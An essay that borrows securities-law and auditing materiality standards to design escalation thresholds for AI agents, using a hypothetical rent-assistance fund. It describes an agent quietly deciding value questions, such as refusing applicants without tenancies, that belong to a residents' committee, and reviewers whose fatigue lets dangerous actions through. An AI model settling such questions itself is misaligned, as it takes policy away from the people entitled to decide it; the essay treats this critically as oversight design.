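# Materiality standards in securities law and auditing as a model for AI escalation thresholds

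## What materiality is, and which AI decisions raise the same problem

A fact or error is material if it matters enough to the people a report serves that someone must disclose it, correct it or report it upward. In US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies and their auditors use materiality to decide which facts they must report, and courts use it afterwards to judge whether they decided correctly.

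People who build AI agents now face a similar sorting problem. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as paying a bill or editing a file, while a chatbot would only answer questions. Someone has to determine which decisions the agent may make alone and which it must escalate, meaning pass to a person or a group such as a committee. The criteria for escalation are new and mostly rough, whereas lawyers and accountants have had decades to develop their criteria for materiality and find where they fail.

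### Why companies disclose, and who checks them

People who buy shares in a public company cannot inspect it themselves, so Congress requires such companies to publish information about themselves. Terrell's *Materiality In Review* (2021), a law-firm guide, describes the aim as giving investors enough information to decide intelligently whether to buy, sell or approve a proposal. According to *Public Companies*, an introductory page by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, the federal agency that enforces these laws), a public company files an annual report with audited accounts, further reports during the year, and notices of major events such as a bankruptcy or a new director. Anyone can read the filings online for free.

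A company does not have to disclose a fact just because it is material. *Key Concepts*, a handbook chapter, explains that there is no general federal duty to disclose; the duty arises in defined circumstances, such as when an SEC form requires a particular item. The SEC's definition, which Terrell quotes, uses "material" to limit what such a requirement covers, so materiality narrows a duty that another rule has created. Similarly, a threshold for an AI agent has no effect until someone has decided that the agent must report, and to whom.

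Management prepares the company's accounts. An auditor, an outside accountant who must be independent of the company, then examines them and gives an opinion on whether they present its affairs fairly "in all material respects". The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of public companies. Its standard *AS 1000* requires the auditor to reach reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty. The auditor looks for misstatements, which are amounts or disclosures in the financial statements that depart from the accounting rules, by error or on purpose. A firm that records a January sale as revenue for the previous December has misstated its December revenue, whether a clerk misread the date or the chief executive wanted to inflate the year's results.

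If an employee spots that sale, she tells her manager, who can correct the entry and end the matter there. If nobody inside the company corrects it, the auditor may find it. The PCAOB's *AS 2810* requires the auditor to collect every misstatement that is not clearly trivial and report them to management, which can then correct them. If management declines, the auditor judges whether the remaining errors are material, individually or together. If they are, the accounts do not get a clean opinion. The audit committee, made up of board members who oversee financial reporting, sits above management. It hears from the auditor about significant adjustments, and it also hears about illegal acts unless they are clearly inconsequential. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), a statement of staff views, says the duty to inform the committee of illegal acts applies whether or not they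 have a material effect on the accounts. Finally, the accounts go to the regulator, whose staff may review them, and to the public.

Materiality determines both what a company discloses to investors and what gets reported to its management, with a lower threshold for management. The PCAOB warns auditors that "clearly trivial" means something of a smaller order of magnitude than "not material", so an error far too small to trouble investors still goes to management. The lower threshold makes sense because a manager can deal with the error in a few minutes, while a published report takes up the attention of everyone who reads it. Escalation by an AI agent is closer to internal reporting, so a designer who used the investor threshold for it would probably set it too high.

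### Rules and standards

Such a bar can be a bright-line rule or a judgment standard. A bright-line rule is a criterion that people can apply without judgment, such as a sum, a date or a listed event. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, where proof that a driver went faster is enough to establish a violation. A judgment standard states a purpose or test and leaves its application to the person deciding, as when a law requires motorists to drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions.

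In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content only afterwards, typically from a court. A speed limit of 65 is too strict on an empty road at noon and too lax in fog. A requirement to drive at a "reasonable" speed suits both conditions, but drivers have to guess how a court will interpret it.

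Materiality is a judgment standard, but auditors need a number to plan their work. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2105*, they express the materiality level for the accounts as a specified amount and also watch for smaller errors that matter for other reasons.

An AI agent changes the timing that Kaplow describes. If a designer tells the agent to refer "anything the committee would want to decide", the agent itself decides what those words mean in thousands of cases, and nobody reviews its interpretation later, as a court would, unless someone arranges a review.

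### Referring too much and referring too little

The modern definition of materiality comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court warned against setting the bar too low. If companies risked liability for every insignificant omission, the Court reasoned, nervous managers would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The Congressional Research Service's *SEC Securities Disclosure* similarly says that disclosure fails if it leaves out essentials or if it gives readers more than they can cope with.

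An agent that refers everything fails in the second way. It saves nobody any work and wears out the people who are supposed to check it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares two safeguards on the same coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers five hundred. Under the second, the reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit by the three-hundredth harmless request and approves a dangerous action later in the queue, although Turan supposes most people would call that safeguard the safer one.

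Turan simulated a reviewer who reads reliably up to a fixed number of requests and less and less reliably after that, then tested the safeguard on 125 actions, most of them hard to judge. When the reviewer was reliable for 50 requests, 39% of the dangerous actions got through if the safeguard referred everything. The best result was 22%, when it referred 72% of the actions and let the rest proceed. Turan assumed the decline in attention and tested no human reviewers, so the simulation shows what happens if reviewers tire but not how quickly real ones do.

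*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites several studies of "approval fatigue", in which users who face one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also reports that Microsoft has argued for sending reviewers only the actions with higher impact or greater uncertainty.

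*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says an agent should escalate if its estimated chance of success falls below a set level, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. Once someone has set the levels and listed the irreversible actions, these are bright-line tests that are easy to program, but none of them depends on whose decision it is. The guide comes closer to addressing that when it adds that an agent should escalate tasks outside its defined scope, though this rule depends on how well someone has defined the scope.

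That gap matters because an agent that refers too few decisions lets errors through and also settles questions that belong to other people. The problem is older than AI agents. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argued that programmers who put established government rules into code inevitably alter them, in ways that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review. This can happen without anyone meaning to take a decision away from the legislature, because the programmer has to write something and whatever she writes becomes the rule.

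### An invented rent fund

A hypothetical city fund helps tenants pay their rent. An AI agent decides all 50,000 applications a year. It approves 40,000 grants averaging $1,000, for a total of $40 million, and rejects the other 10,000 applications. Caseworkers can review 50 decisions a week. A residents' committee meets once a month to settle policy questions.

The fund is imaginary but plausible. Ho, a law professor at Stanford, reports that understaffed US state agencies are already experimenting with AI to administer benefits, and that one claims its system taught itself all the state's eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog in a month.

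The caseworkers' 50 decisions a week come to 2,600 a year, a little over 5% of the total. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a percentage does not define an operating policy until someone works out how many cases it will send to humans. At this fund, referring the most doubtful tenth would send the caseworkers 96 cases a week, almost twice what they can read.

A more principled rule has the same problem. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for distributing humanitarian aid, lets the model queue cases for human review but forbids it to reject anyone on its own. The European Union's AI Act also requires effective human oversight of systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, which it classes as high-risk. But under the no-rejection rule, the rent fund's caseworkers would have to review 192 refusals a week. The city could hire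 more caseworkers, and perhaps it should, but with its current staff it must choose which cases they see.

### Errors of fact and choices between values

Two different things can go wrong in those cases. One is an error of fact. For example, the agent might mistake a weekly wage for a monthly one and make a grant to a household that earns too much. A caseworker who has the payslip can find and correct this error.

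Now suppose the fund's rules favour households "at risk of losing their home", and an applicant has been sleeping on her cousin's sofa. The agent reads every document correctly and refuses her because she has no tenancy to lose. No payslip or lease could show that the agent was wrong, because whether the fund is meant for people in her position is a choice between values. If the agent makes that choice the same way every time, it has made a policy that the residents' committee never saw. At the fund's average pace, it would decide more than 4,000 applications between committee meetings.

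A test of confidence may catch the misread wage but will often miss the sofa, since the agent can be quite sure of its answer to a question it had no authority to decide. Human reviewers may miss it too. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that people who treat a model's output as neutral information can unknowingly adopt the values in it. As a remedy, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) proposes building agents that recognise an ethical dilemma and defer to people on it. This need not make the agent much less useful. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much of the work an AI should do and who should keep authority over consequential decisions. The residents' committee could likewise leave all the reading to the agent and decide the question of the sofa itself.

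Either kind of case may need escalating, but not every case does. One misread wage needs a caseworker's attention at most. Hundreds of misread wages with one cause should go to whoever runs the fund. Many value choices, such as how warmly to word a refusal letter, are too minor for a committee that meets twelve times a year.

### The choices in order

The designer of the fund's agent has seven choices to make, and the early ones constrain the later ones. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for escalating AI incidents to international bodies and tested them on ten cases. They found that the triggers depended on how people had already defined harm and what data anyone held, and that gaps in those definitions or data affected everything that relied on them.

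1. Whose judgment decides that a matter is important? Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of different reviewers; the pragmatic one called 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. The choice of audience matters as well. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared AI incidents with companies' securities filings, concluded that a test of financial importance alone is insufficient to capture harms to the people whom AI systems affect.
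2. What number should the designer start from? The fund needs some sum, or some share of its $40 million, above which an error presumably matters.
3. Which exceptions does the number need, for matters that are small in money and serious in kind?
4. How should small matters add up, when each falls below the number and many have the same cause?
5. Which fixed triggers should apply whatever the size?
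6. Who hears about a matter, and how soon: a caseworker this week, the committee next month, or someone else today?
7. How will anyone check the decisions that the agent never referred?

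## Choosing whose judgment the test relies on

Judges decide whether a fact was material by working out what a hypothetical "reasonable investor" would have thought of it. The US Supreme Court developed this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) and *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011). In *Basic* and *Matrixx*, one side asked the Court to replace the reasonable investor's judgment with a simpler rule, and the Court refused.

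The designer of the rent fund's agent needs a similar figure, because "refer the important decisions" means little until someone says important to whom.

### What a shareholder would want to know before voting

In February 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries from TSC's founder and his family. Five of National's nominees joined TSC's board of ten. That October the board agreed to sell all of TSC's assets to National, and TSC's shareholders would get National shares and warrants (rights to buy more shares) in return. The two companies sent the shareholders a proxy statement, a document that asks for their votes, and recommended the deal.

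Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, arguing that the statement left out facts about how much control National already had over TSC and how good the price was. The appeals court agreed, and defined material facts as all those that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, replaced this with a test that requires a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the missing fact important in deciding how to vote.

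The difference is large in practice because some reasonable person might care about almost anything. A company that had to disclose whatever might matter would disclose nearly everything, which is why the Court worried about burying shareholders in trivia.

The standard "would consider important" is easier to meet than "would have changed her vote", since a shareholder can consider a fact important and still approve the sale. Northway did not have to prove that anyone would have voted differently.

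The Court also described a material fact as one that the reasonable investor would have seen as significantly altering the "total mix" of information already available to investors. For example, the proxy statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it did disclose that National owned 34% of TSC, that nobody else owned more than 10%, that half the directors were National's nominees, and that one of them was National's president. A reader who knew all that might have learned little from his extra title. The Court added that if the statement had left out the 34% stake and the five nominees, the omission would have been material as a matter of law, without the need for a trial.

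The dispute about price was harder. An investment bank had called the deal fair, partly because it offered a "substantial premium" over the market value of TSC's shares. The bank later explained that it had valued National's warrants at about $3.50 each, although they were trading at $5.25. The holder of a common share in TSC stood to gain 22% with the warrants at $5.25, but only 2% with them at $3.50. The companies replied that TSC's shares had already risen because people expected the deal, and that the gain measured from early October was 14% even at the bank's valuation. The Court left it to a trial to decide whether shareholders had been misled and whether the difference was material. Even with all the figures available, someone still had to judge how a shareholder would have understood them.

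The rent fund's agent should refer what the residents' committee *would* want to decide. If it were told to refer anything the committee *might* want to decide, it could justify referring all 50,000 applications. The total mix explains why the agent should not ask the same question twice. The first applicant who has been sleeping on her cousin's sofa raises a question that the committee has never considered. If the committee rules that such people qualify, a second application like hers adds nothing to what the committee knows, and the agent can apply the ruling.

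### Merger talks that may come to nothing

The facts in TSC already existed when the shareholders voted. *Basic* was about an event that might never have happened.

Basic Incorporated made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. From September 1976, its directors and officers met and spoke by telephone with a larger company, Combustion Engineering, about a possible merger. Basic's shares began to trade heavily, and three times in 1977 and 1978 the company denied that it was negotiating or that it knew of any reason for the trading. In December 1978, its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold between the first denial and the announcement sued, arguing that the denials had kept the price down.

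According to the opinion, printed in full in CCH's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the trial court held that the talks were immaterial because they were not certain enough to lead to an agreement. The appeals court held that the denials themselves made the talks material, since any discussions would show the denials to be untrue. The Supreme Court rejected both views, the second because a false denial can concern something unimportant. If Basic's president had falsely denied having lunch with someone from Combustion, for example, the lunch might still have been unimportant.

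The company defended a version of the trial court's view, under which talks become material only when the two sides agree in principle on the price and structure of the deal. There were three arguments for this rule:

- Most early talks collapse, so news of them might give investors false hope. The Court answered, quoting another judge, that this "assumes that investors are nitwits" who cannot grasp that a merger might fall through.
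- Companies need secrecy while they negotiate. The Court said that this might bear on *when* a company must speak, but has nothing to do with whether investors would find the talks important. A company that wants to keep quiet can generally say "no comment".
- A bright-line rule is easier for managers to follow. The Court accepted this but did not think it a good enough reason. If one event always settles whether something is material, the rule will inevitably catch some unimportant cases or miss some important ones.

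The Court replaced the rule with an approach from an earlier appeals case. Under this approach, the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude, meaning how much it would matter if it happened. To judge probability, a court can look for signs of serious interest at the top of the company, such as board resolutions or instructions to investment bankers. To judge magnitude, it can look at the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price. The Court agreed with Judge Friendly, who had written that being bought out is "the most important event that can occur in a small corporation's life", and that talks about it can therefore become material early, even though most such talks fail.

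### Why a 4% effect does not settle the matter

Suppose a share trades at $50, and the company is secretly discussing a takeover at $70 a share. The talks have a 10% chance of success, and if they fail the share will stay at $50. The expected gain is 10% of $20, or $2, which is 4% of the share price.

The calculation doesn't settle whether 4% is enough. For a share that often moves 3% in a day, 4% is little more than ordinary noise, but for a water utility whose shares rarely move by 1%, it is a large move. The Court gave no figure, and approvingly quoted a committee that had told the SEC in 1977 that nobody could turn materiality into a numerical formula. Auditors do often start from 5%, but usually 5% of a company's profit rather than its share price.

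It is unclear whether probability and magnitude should be multiplied. NYU Law's case summary, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, describes the test as their product, but the Court itself spoke of "balancing" the two. Multiplication gives the same 4% for a 10% chance of a 40% premium and for a 40% chance of a 10% premium, while a judge who balances could reasonably think that one of these matters more.

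I think the calculation is still worth doing because it shows where two people disagree. One may think the chance of a takeover is 2% and the other 20%, in which case they should look at the board's minutes. Or they may agree on the 4% and disagree about whether investors would care.

The same goes for the rent fund. Suppose the agent learns there is about a 20% chance that the county will close a shelter with 300 beds. The expected number of people losing a bed is 60. That estimate is useful, but the agent can't tell from it whether the committee would want to discuss in advance how the fund should treat people without a tenancy.

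### Evidence that falls short of proof

In *Matrixx*, the company wanted a statistical cut-off. Matrixx sold Zicam, a nasal cold remedy that accounted for 70% of its sales, according to the government's brief included in the SEC's *Matrixx Initiatives Inc. v. Siracusano*. Shareholders alleged that the company had promoted the product's safety and prospects while failing to disclose reports from doctors and researchers that some users had lost their sense of smell.

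Matrixx argued that such reports are immaterial unless they are statistically significant, meaning roughly that chance alone would be unlikely to produce so many. A handful of reports will rarely pass that test. Applying it requires knowing how many people had used Zicam and how many people with colds lose their sense of smell anyway.

Matrixx's argument reflected a reasonable worry. In the U.S. Supreme Court hearing transcript for *Matrixx Initiatives v. James Siracusano* (2011), the company's lawyer begins by saying that drug companies receive anecdotal reports of harm almost every day. If every report were material, investors would receive news of headaches and rashes all year.

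All nine justices nevertheless rejected the cut-off. Cooley's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality in Life Sciences* quotes the Court's reasoning that doctors and regulators sometimes act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so reasonable investors sometimes would too. The Court did agree that the mere existence of reports is not enough. Cozen O'Connor's *Supreme Court Noses the Door Open a Bit Wider for Plaintiffs* explains that there must be "something more", which can come from the source, content and context of the reports. Here, three medical professionals had contacted the company. The ruling allowed the shareholders' lawsuit to go ahead but did not establish that Zicam had harmed anyone.

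Probability and magnitude help to explain the result. Suppose an investor thought there was only a 10% chance that the reports were right and that the company would then have to withdraw Zicam, which made up 70% of its sales. She would put the expected loss at 7% of sales, and that would matter to her even without a test showing that the reports were statistically significant.

Brecher criticized the decision in the title of her law-journal note, *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, saying it threw corporations "off the scent" of what materiality means. She has a point, since "source, content and context" gives a company's lawyer much less guidance than a significance test does. But a significance test measures the wrong thing, because it considers how strong the evidence is and leaves out how bad the harm would be.

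The fund's agent should report some patterns of errors that are not statistically significant, although its designer may be tempted to use the same cut-off. Suppose three housing lawyers write in, each with a client whose disability payments the agent had counted as wages. Three cases among 10,000 refusals prove nothing about the error rate, but the lawyers know the rules and describe the same mistake, which could easily affect hundreds of households.

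### Objections to the reasonable investor

No real investor is much like the reasonable investor. Some people buy shares on a relative's tip, index funds buy everything on a list, and professional traders study every filing. The usual reply is that the reasonable investor is a standard for how much intelligence and attention a company should assume in its readers, not a description of a real person. *Basic* also offers a more practical reply. Market professionals consider most of what companies announce, and their trading affects the price, so even someone who has never opened a filing pays a price that depends on those announcements. I find this mostly convincing for shares, but it requires a market, and the rent fund has nothing like a share price through which careful readers protect careless ones.

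Real investors also differ. A day trader may care about a rumour that a pension fund would ignore. Courts deal with this by assessing materiality once, for one hypothetical investor, instead of separately for each plaintiff. The Supreme Court said in *Basic* that the standard does not vary with who brings the case, and the Harvard Law Review's comment on *Amgen Inc. v. Connecticut Retirement* (2013) describes materiality as an issue common to the whole class of investors. I think this convenient approach is usually fair, because the day trader and the pension fund both need to know what the share is worth.

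Hindsight is a more serious problem. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 on statements that Basic had made in 1977 and 1978, and by then everyone knew the merger had happened. People who know an outcome tend to think it was easy to foresee. To counter this, judges applying the test consider what was significant at the time, using evidence from that time, such as board resolutions. The Court also cited a case in which a judge had found merger talks material although they never led to an offer, so judges don't simply work backwards from the outcome. But a judge can't forget the outcome just because she is told to ignore it. Whoever reviews the rent fund's decisions could do better by first reading the file as the agent saw it, and only then learning what happened to the tenant.

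Finally, the standard seems partly circular. Once a court holds that merger talks are material, companies disclose them, analysts watch for them and prices respond to them. The next court can then cite those price movements as proof that investors care. But the owner of a share trading at $25 would care about an offer of $46 even if no court had ever mentioned mergers. The law probably shapes investors' expectations most in borderline cases, where it is least clear how the information affects their interests.

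An AI agent could make the test much more circular. If it spends a year refusing everyone without a tenancy, the caseworkers will come to think of that as the fund's policy. If asked whether the question is important enough for the committee, they may honestly say no, because they believe it was settled long ago.

The three cases give some reason to doubt that judges apply the test well. In *TSC*, the appeals court thought the omissions so important that no trial was necessary, and all eight justices who took part disagreed. In *Basic*, three courts applied three different tests to the same merger talks. This is weak evidence, because the courts were partly arguing about what the test should be and because easy cases seldom reach the Supreme Court. The cases also don't show how close the judges came to what investors think. Finding out would require giving the same facts to judges and investors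 and comparing their answers.

Courts do sometimes have a clue about what real people thought. *Basic* accepts that trading by insiders can be a sign of materiality. If a director hears about merger talks and immediately buys shares, he presumably thought the talks were important. The rent fund could similarly look at which applications caseworkers took to their manager when they decided applications themselves.

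### When the people affected want different things

The reasonable investor standard works as well as it does because investors share an interest in accurate prices. People who bought Basic's shares during the denials gained from the low price at the sellers' expense, but before knowing whether they would be buying or selling, both groups would have wanted the price to reflect the truth.

The people affected by the rent fund may have no such common interest. If the fund gives $1,000 to someone sleeping on a sofa, a tenant who is behind with her rent may not get it. Her landlord would want the money to go to tenants. A taxpayer may want the fund to spend less. Giving them all the same accurate information would not resolve this, because they disagree about whom the fund should help.

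I think this problem is a less serious obstacle to borrowing the test than it looks, because materiality is about whether a fact matters to a decision, not which decision to make. Two investors can agree that merger talks are important even if one would buy and the other would sell. Similarly, the tenant and the woman on the sofa want opposite rulings, but both would say that the ruling is important and that somebody with authority should make it. We only need them to agree on those two points to decide what to escalate.

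A test based on what the typical person would consider important can miss risks that the typical person has never had to think about. Suppose the agent sends every letter to the address on the applicant's lease. Most people would think this too dull to discuss. But an applicant who has fled a violent partner may still have her name on the lease of the home they shared, and the letter could tell him that she is looking for somewhere else to live.

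So the test needs some way to count serious effects on a few people. Securities law offers little help, since its reasonable investor cares about harm to a stranger mainly when it costs the company money.

### The European test, and disclosure as a way to govern AI

The European Union has a wider test, called double materiality. Under its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022, a large company must report on a social or environmental matter if either the matter could affect the company's finances or the company has a significant effect on people or the environment. A company whose factory poisons a river at no cost to the company might have nothing to tell its investors, but it would still have to report the poisoning because of the harm to the environment.

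Under the EU's 2023 reporting standards, a company judges such effects by how grave, how widespread and how hard to put right the harm is, and by how likely it is. For possible harms to human rights, severity takes precedence over likelihood instead of simply being multiplied by it. This rule would help with the letter to the violent partner. Perhaps only one letter in several thousand would do such harm, but the harm would be terrible and irreversible.

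EU law still includes both halves of the double materiality test, but for fewer companies than its supporters had hoped. After businesses complained about the cost of reporting, the EU limited the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. Widening the audience for any threshold could lead to similar complaints, because more kinds of effect then count and somebody has to look for all of them.

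The directive solves only part of the problem for AI. Under it, effects on people count, but the company still judges which of them are significant. Reporting an effect is also different from handing over a decision. If the fund's agent published an excellent annual report on how it had treated people without a tenancy, it would still have made the policy itself.

The SEC could govern AI by requiring public companies to tell investors about the risks of the AI systems they build or use. One advantage is that the SEC already has the power to make companies file reports and to punish false ones. Another is that anyone can read the filings, so journalists and worried customers would benefit as well as shareholders.

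But it would mainly protect shareholders. Suppose the company that built the fund's agent has sales of $2 billion a year, including $500,000 from the city. If the agent wrongly refused hundreds of families and the city cancelled the contract, the company would lose 0.025% of its sales. Its investors would hardly notice, unless the news frightened off other customers. The error would probably be immaterial, even though the families had lost their homes. *Whose Risks Count?* reached a similar conclusion when it compared AI incidents with companies' filings. The scheme also wouldn't cover the city, or any company with no duty to report to the SEC.

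Disclosure to investors may therefore be a useful addition to other rules. It can't tell an agent which decisions belong to someone else.

### Three candidates for the agent's reference person

The simplest substitute for the reasonable investor is the person who gave the agent its task. At the rent fund, this is the manager who set the agent up. She is a real person, she knows what she meant by her instructions, and the agent can ask her. For many agents, the person who gave the task is the right choice. If someone asks an agent to book her a hotel, her opinion about whether a shared bathroom is important should settle the matter.

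The manager of a public fund is in a different position, because neither the money nor the rules are hers. She may also prefer not to hear about difficult cases. If the city judges her by how quickly she clears applications, every referral makes her look worse. In *Basic*, the Court was suspicious of a rule that seemed aimed at the comfort of corporate managers, and an agent that refers only what its manager wants to hear about deserves the same suspicion.

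A reasonable member of the affected public is closer to the reasonable investor. She would care about the sofa, and probably about the letters if someone explained the danger. But the designer has to decide whether she is a tenant, a homeless person, a landlord or a taxpayer, and that choice may determine the answer. The wide disagreement among Turan's simulated reviewers about which actions were safe suggests that an agent's idea of a "reasonable" person depends heavily on the description it receives.

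The other problem is that she would consider too many decisions important. A refusal matters greatly to someone who can't pay her rent, even when the rules are perfectly clear and the agent has applied them correctly. Her judgment would show how much the decision matters to her, but not whether the agent was entitled to make it. All 10,000 refusals would pass her test, and the caseworkers can review only 2,600 decisions a year.

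That leaves the body with the right to decide, which for questions of policy is the residents' committee. The agent has to guess what the committee would want to see, but the committee can correct a wrong guess at its next meeting. This is a great advantage over the reasonable investor in *Basic*, who is hypothetical and so can't correct the Supreme Court.

The members of a real committee may know nothing about domestic violence, or may all be comfortable homeowners. They may also be glad to leave an unpopular question to the agent and blame it afterwards. If the agent predicted what these people would ask for, it would copy their blind spots. Securities law deals with a similar problem by using the standard of a reasonable investor, so a company can't excuse an omission by pointing out that its actual shareholders are lazy.

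### The reference person for the rent fund

I would combine the committee's authority with the public's point of view. The fund's reference person should be a conscientious member of the residents' committee who knows what the committee has already decided and understands how the choice would affect applicants, including unusual ones. The agent should refer a policy question if there is a substantial likelihood that this person would want the committee to decide it.

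The case of the woman on the sofa easily passes the test. The fund's rules don't say whether she counts as "at risk of losing her home", the answer will affect other people, and a conscientious member would not want a machine to settle it. The question about letters also passes once the member understands what could happen to someone who has fled her partner, but the question of how warmly to word a refusal does not.

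A misread wage doesn't pass the test either, because it raises no question of policy. For errors of fact, the fund should use the judgment of someone less senior, such as a competent caseworker, and ask whether she would want to correct the error given everything else she has to do this week.

Committee members will sometimes disagree about what is important enough for a meeting, and many committees already have a rule for this. If any two members can put an item on the agenda, the agent can ask whether two conscientious members would be likely to do so. That is easier to answer than whether "the committee" would care, and it stops a comfortable majority from keeping a question off the agenda.

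The committee should approve the wording of the test, preferably after deciding which of a dozen invented cases it would want to see. If its members can't agree on most of the cases, the agent is unlikely to predict what they want, and it's better to learn that before the agent decides any real applications.

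## Setting a number to start from

A conscientious member of the residents' committee could read any single case and say whether she wanted the committee to decide it, but she can't read 50,000 cases. Her test also doesn't establish how hard anyone should look for mistakes. Auditors have the same difficulty, because a large company records millions of transactions a year and they can check only a small share. They must decide how big an error would have to be to matter before they know whether there are any.

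The auditor starts by choosing a sum of money as the materiality level. The PCAOB's AS 2105 requires her to consider the company's earnings and other relevant factors, but it gives her no percentage to apply. The international standard, ISA 320, offers some example percentages. It appears in *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

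### The amounts an auditor sets

Suppose a manufacturer earns $80 million before tax. The auditor first chooses a base, which is the figure in the accounts that she will take a percentage of. For a for-profit company, she will often choose profit before tax. The IAASB also mentions revenue, gross profit, expenses, equity and net assets, and tells auditors to consider which figures readers of the accounts focus on. If a company has borrowed all its money, its lenders may care more about the assets they could seize than about this year's earnings.

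Next she chooses a percentage, most commonly 5% of profit. The Journal of Accountancy justified this figure in 2005 by assuming that a change of 5% or less in net income would not influence a reasonable investor, but nobody derived that assumption from data on investors. Georgiev (2017) says in *Too Big to Disclose* that companies and their auditors developed such rules of thumb because the courts' test was vague and the SEC gave them little guidance. Another such rule was the "five-minute rule", under which a matter was material if the board needed more than five minutes to discuss it.

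The percentage has to suit the figure it is applied to. Revenue is usually much larger than profit, so the same percentage of revenue would give a much larger amount. The IAASB's examples are 5% of pretax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body.

For the manufacturer, 5% of $80 million gives an overall materiality of $4 million. The auditor plans her work around this amount and, at the end, uses it to help judge whether the remaining errors are material to the accounts as a whole. It is only a starting point, and in 1999 the SEC's staff objected to auditors who relied on such a number alone.

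Some parts of the accounts need a lower materiality level. If the company rents a warehouse from its chief executive's brother, shareholders may care about a $300,000 error in the rent, because they want to know whether the brother is getting a favour. The PCAOB gives conflicts of interest in such dealings as an example, and the IAASB adds managers' pay and a drug company's research spending. The auditor sets these lower levels in advance so that she checks those accounts more closely. Both bodies accept that it is impractical to design tests for every small error that might matter because of its nature, so she has to name the sensitive accounts first.

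She then sets tolerable misstatement, the amount she uses to plan her tests of each account. If she designed every test to catch only errors of $4 million or more, she might miss a $2.5 million error in inventory and a $2 million error in the money customers owe, which together exceed $4 million. She therefore sets tolerable misstatement at 75% of overall materiality, or $3 million, which leaves $1 million for errors that she doesn't find or the company doesn't correct.

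The lower amount makes her check more items, but it doesn't guarantee that she will find those two errors, because both are still smaller than $3 million. Suppose the inventory is worth $300 million, and she picks dollars at random and checks the item that each belongs to. If a fraction p of the dollars is wrong, the chance of missing all of them in n picks is (1 − p)^n. She needs about 3/p picks to get that chance below 5%. An error of $4 million affects 1.33% of the dollars, so she would need about 225 picks to be 95% sure of hitting it. An error of $3 million affects 1% and needs about 300. With those extra picks, her chance of hitting the $2.5 million error rises from 85% to 92%.

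The PCAOB asks the auditor to reduce the risk that errors will add up to a material amount to "an appropriately low level" and lets her decide how low that is. She must consider what went wrong in previous years. At a company with a history of errors, she might choose 50%, or $2 million, and do more work.

The last sum is the clearly trivial amount, set here at 5% of overall materiality, or $200,000. She need not list errors below it. She keeps it low because small errors can add up. Twenty errors just under $200,000, all in the same direction, would total nearly $4 million, and none would be on her list.

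### When profits collapse

The following year the manufacturer's profit falls to $8 million, but its sales stay at $1 billion. The same 5% now gives $400,000. The factories and warehouses are as big as before, yet the auditor would have to look for errors a tenth as large. With a tolerable misstatement of $300,000, she would need about 3,000 picks from the inventory instead of 300.

If the company had earned $80 million in each of the two previous years, she could choose among these levels:

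| Choice | Calculation | Overall materiality |
|---|---|---|
| Keep this year's profit as the base | 5% of $8 million | $400,000 |
| Average the last three years' profit | 5% of $56 million | $2.8 million |
| Change the base to revenue | 0.4% of $1 billion | $4 million |

The best choice depends on why profits fell. If a fire destroyed a factory and the insurance didn't cover it, next year's profit will probably look like last year's, and an average is a better guide to the company's size. The IAASB allows auditors to use a "normalized" profit after an exceptional rise or fall, and suggests that revenue or gross profit may be a better base if profits swing wildly every year. But if customers are leaving for good, investors will be watching whether the company makes any profit at all, so the auditor should keep the $400,000, even though it makes the audit much more expensive.

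In a bad year, the larger thresholds can let through errors that are large relative to profit. With a threshold of $4 million, the auditor might accept a reported profit of $8 million when the true figure was $4.1 million. If she had used 1% of revenue, as in the IAASB's example for a not-for-profit, the threshold would have been $10 million, more than the company's entire profit.

Something like this happened at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. *Audit Materiality and Audit Effort* (Dwyer, Brennan and Kirwan, 2022) recounts an earlier analysis of its 1997 accounts. Enron reported net income of $105 million, but its auditor, Arthur Andersen, based its threshold of $55 million on a higher "normalised" income. The uncorrected errors came to $51 million, which was just below the threshold but almost half of the reported income and about ten times what a 5% rule would have allowed.

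Adjusted bases are now common in Britain. Dwyer and colleagues cite research by Hallman and others, who found them in 61% of UK audits, where they produced a higher threshold 88% of the time. Hallman's team also found that auditors were more likely to use one when it reduced their work on complex estimates. This suggests that auditors may choose adjusted bases to save work, but Dwyer and colleagues found some evidence against that. Among 328 large UK companies in 2015, audits with adjusted bases cost more, other things being equal, perhaps because a fire or a restructuring gives the auditor more to check. Fees are an imperfect measure of work, since auditors also charge more for risk.

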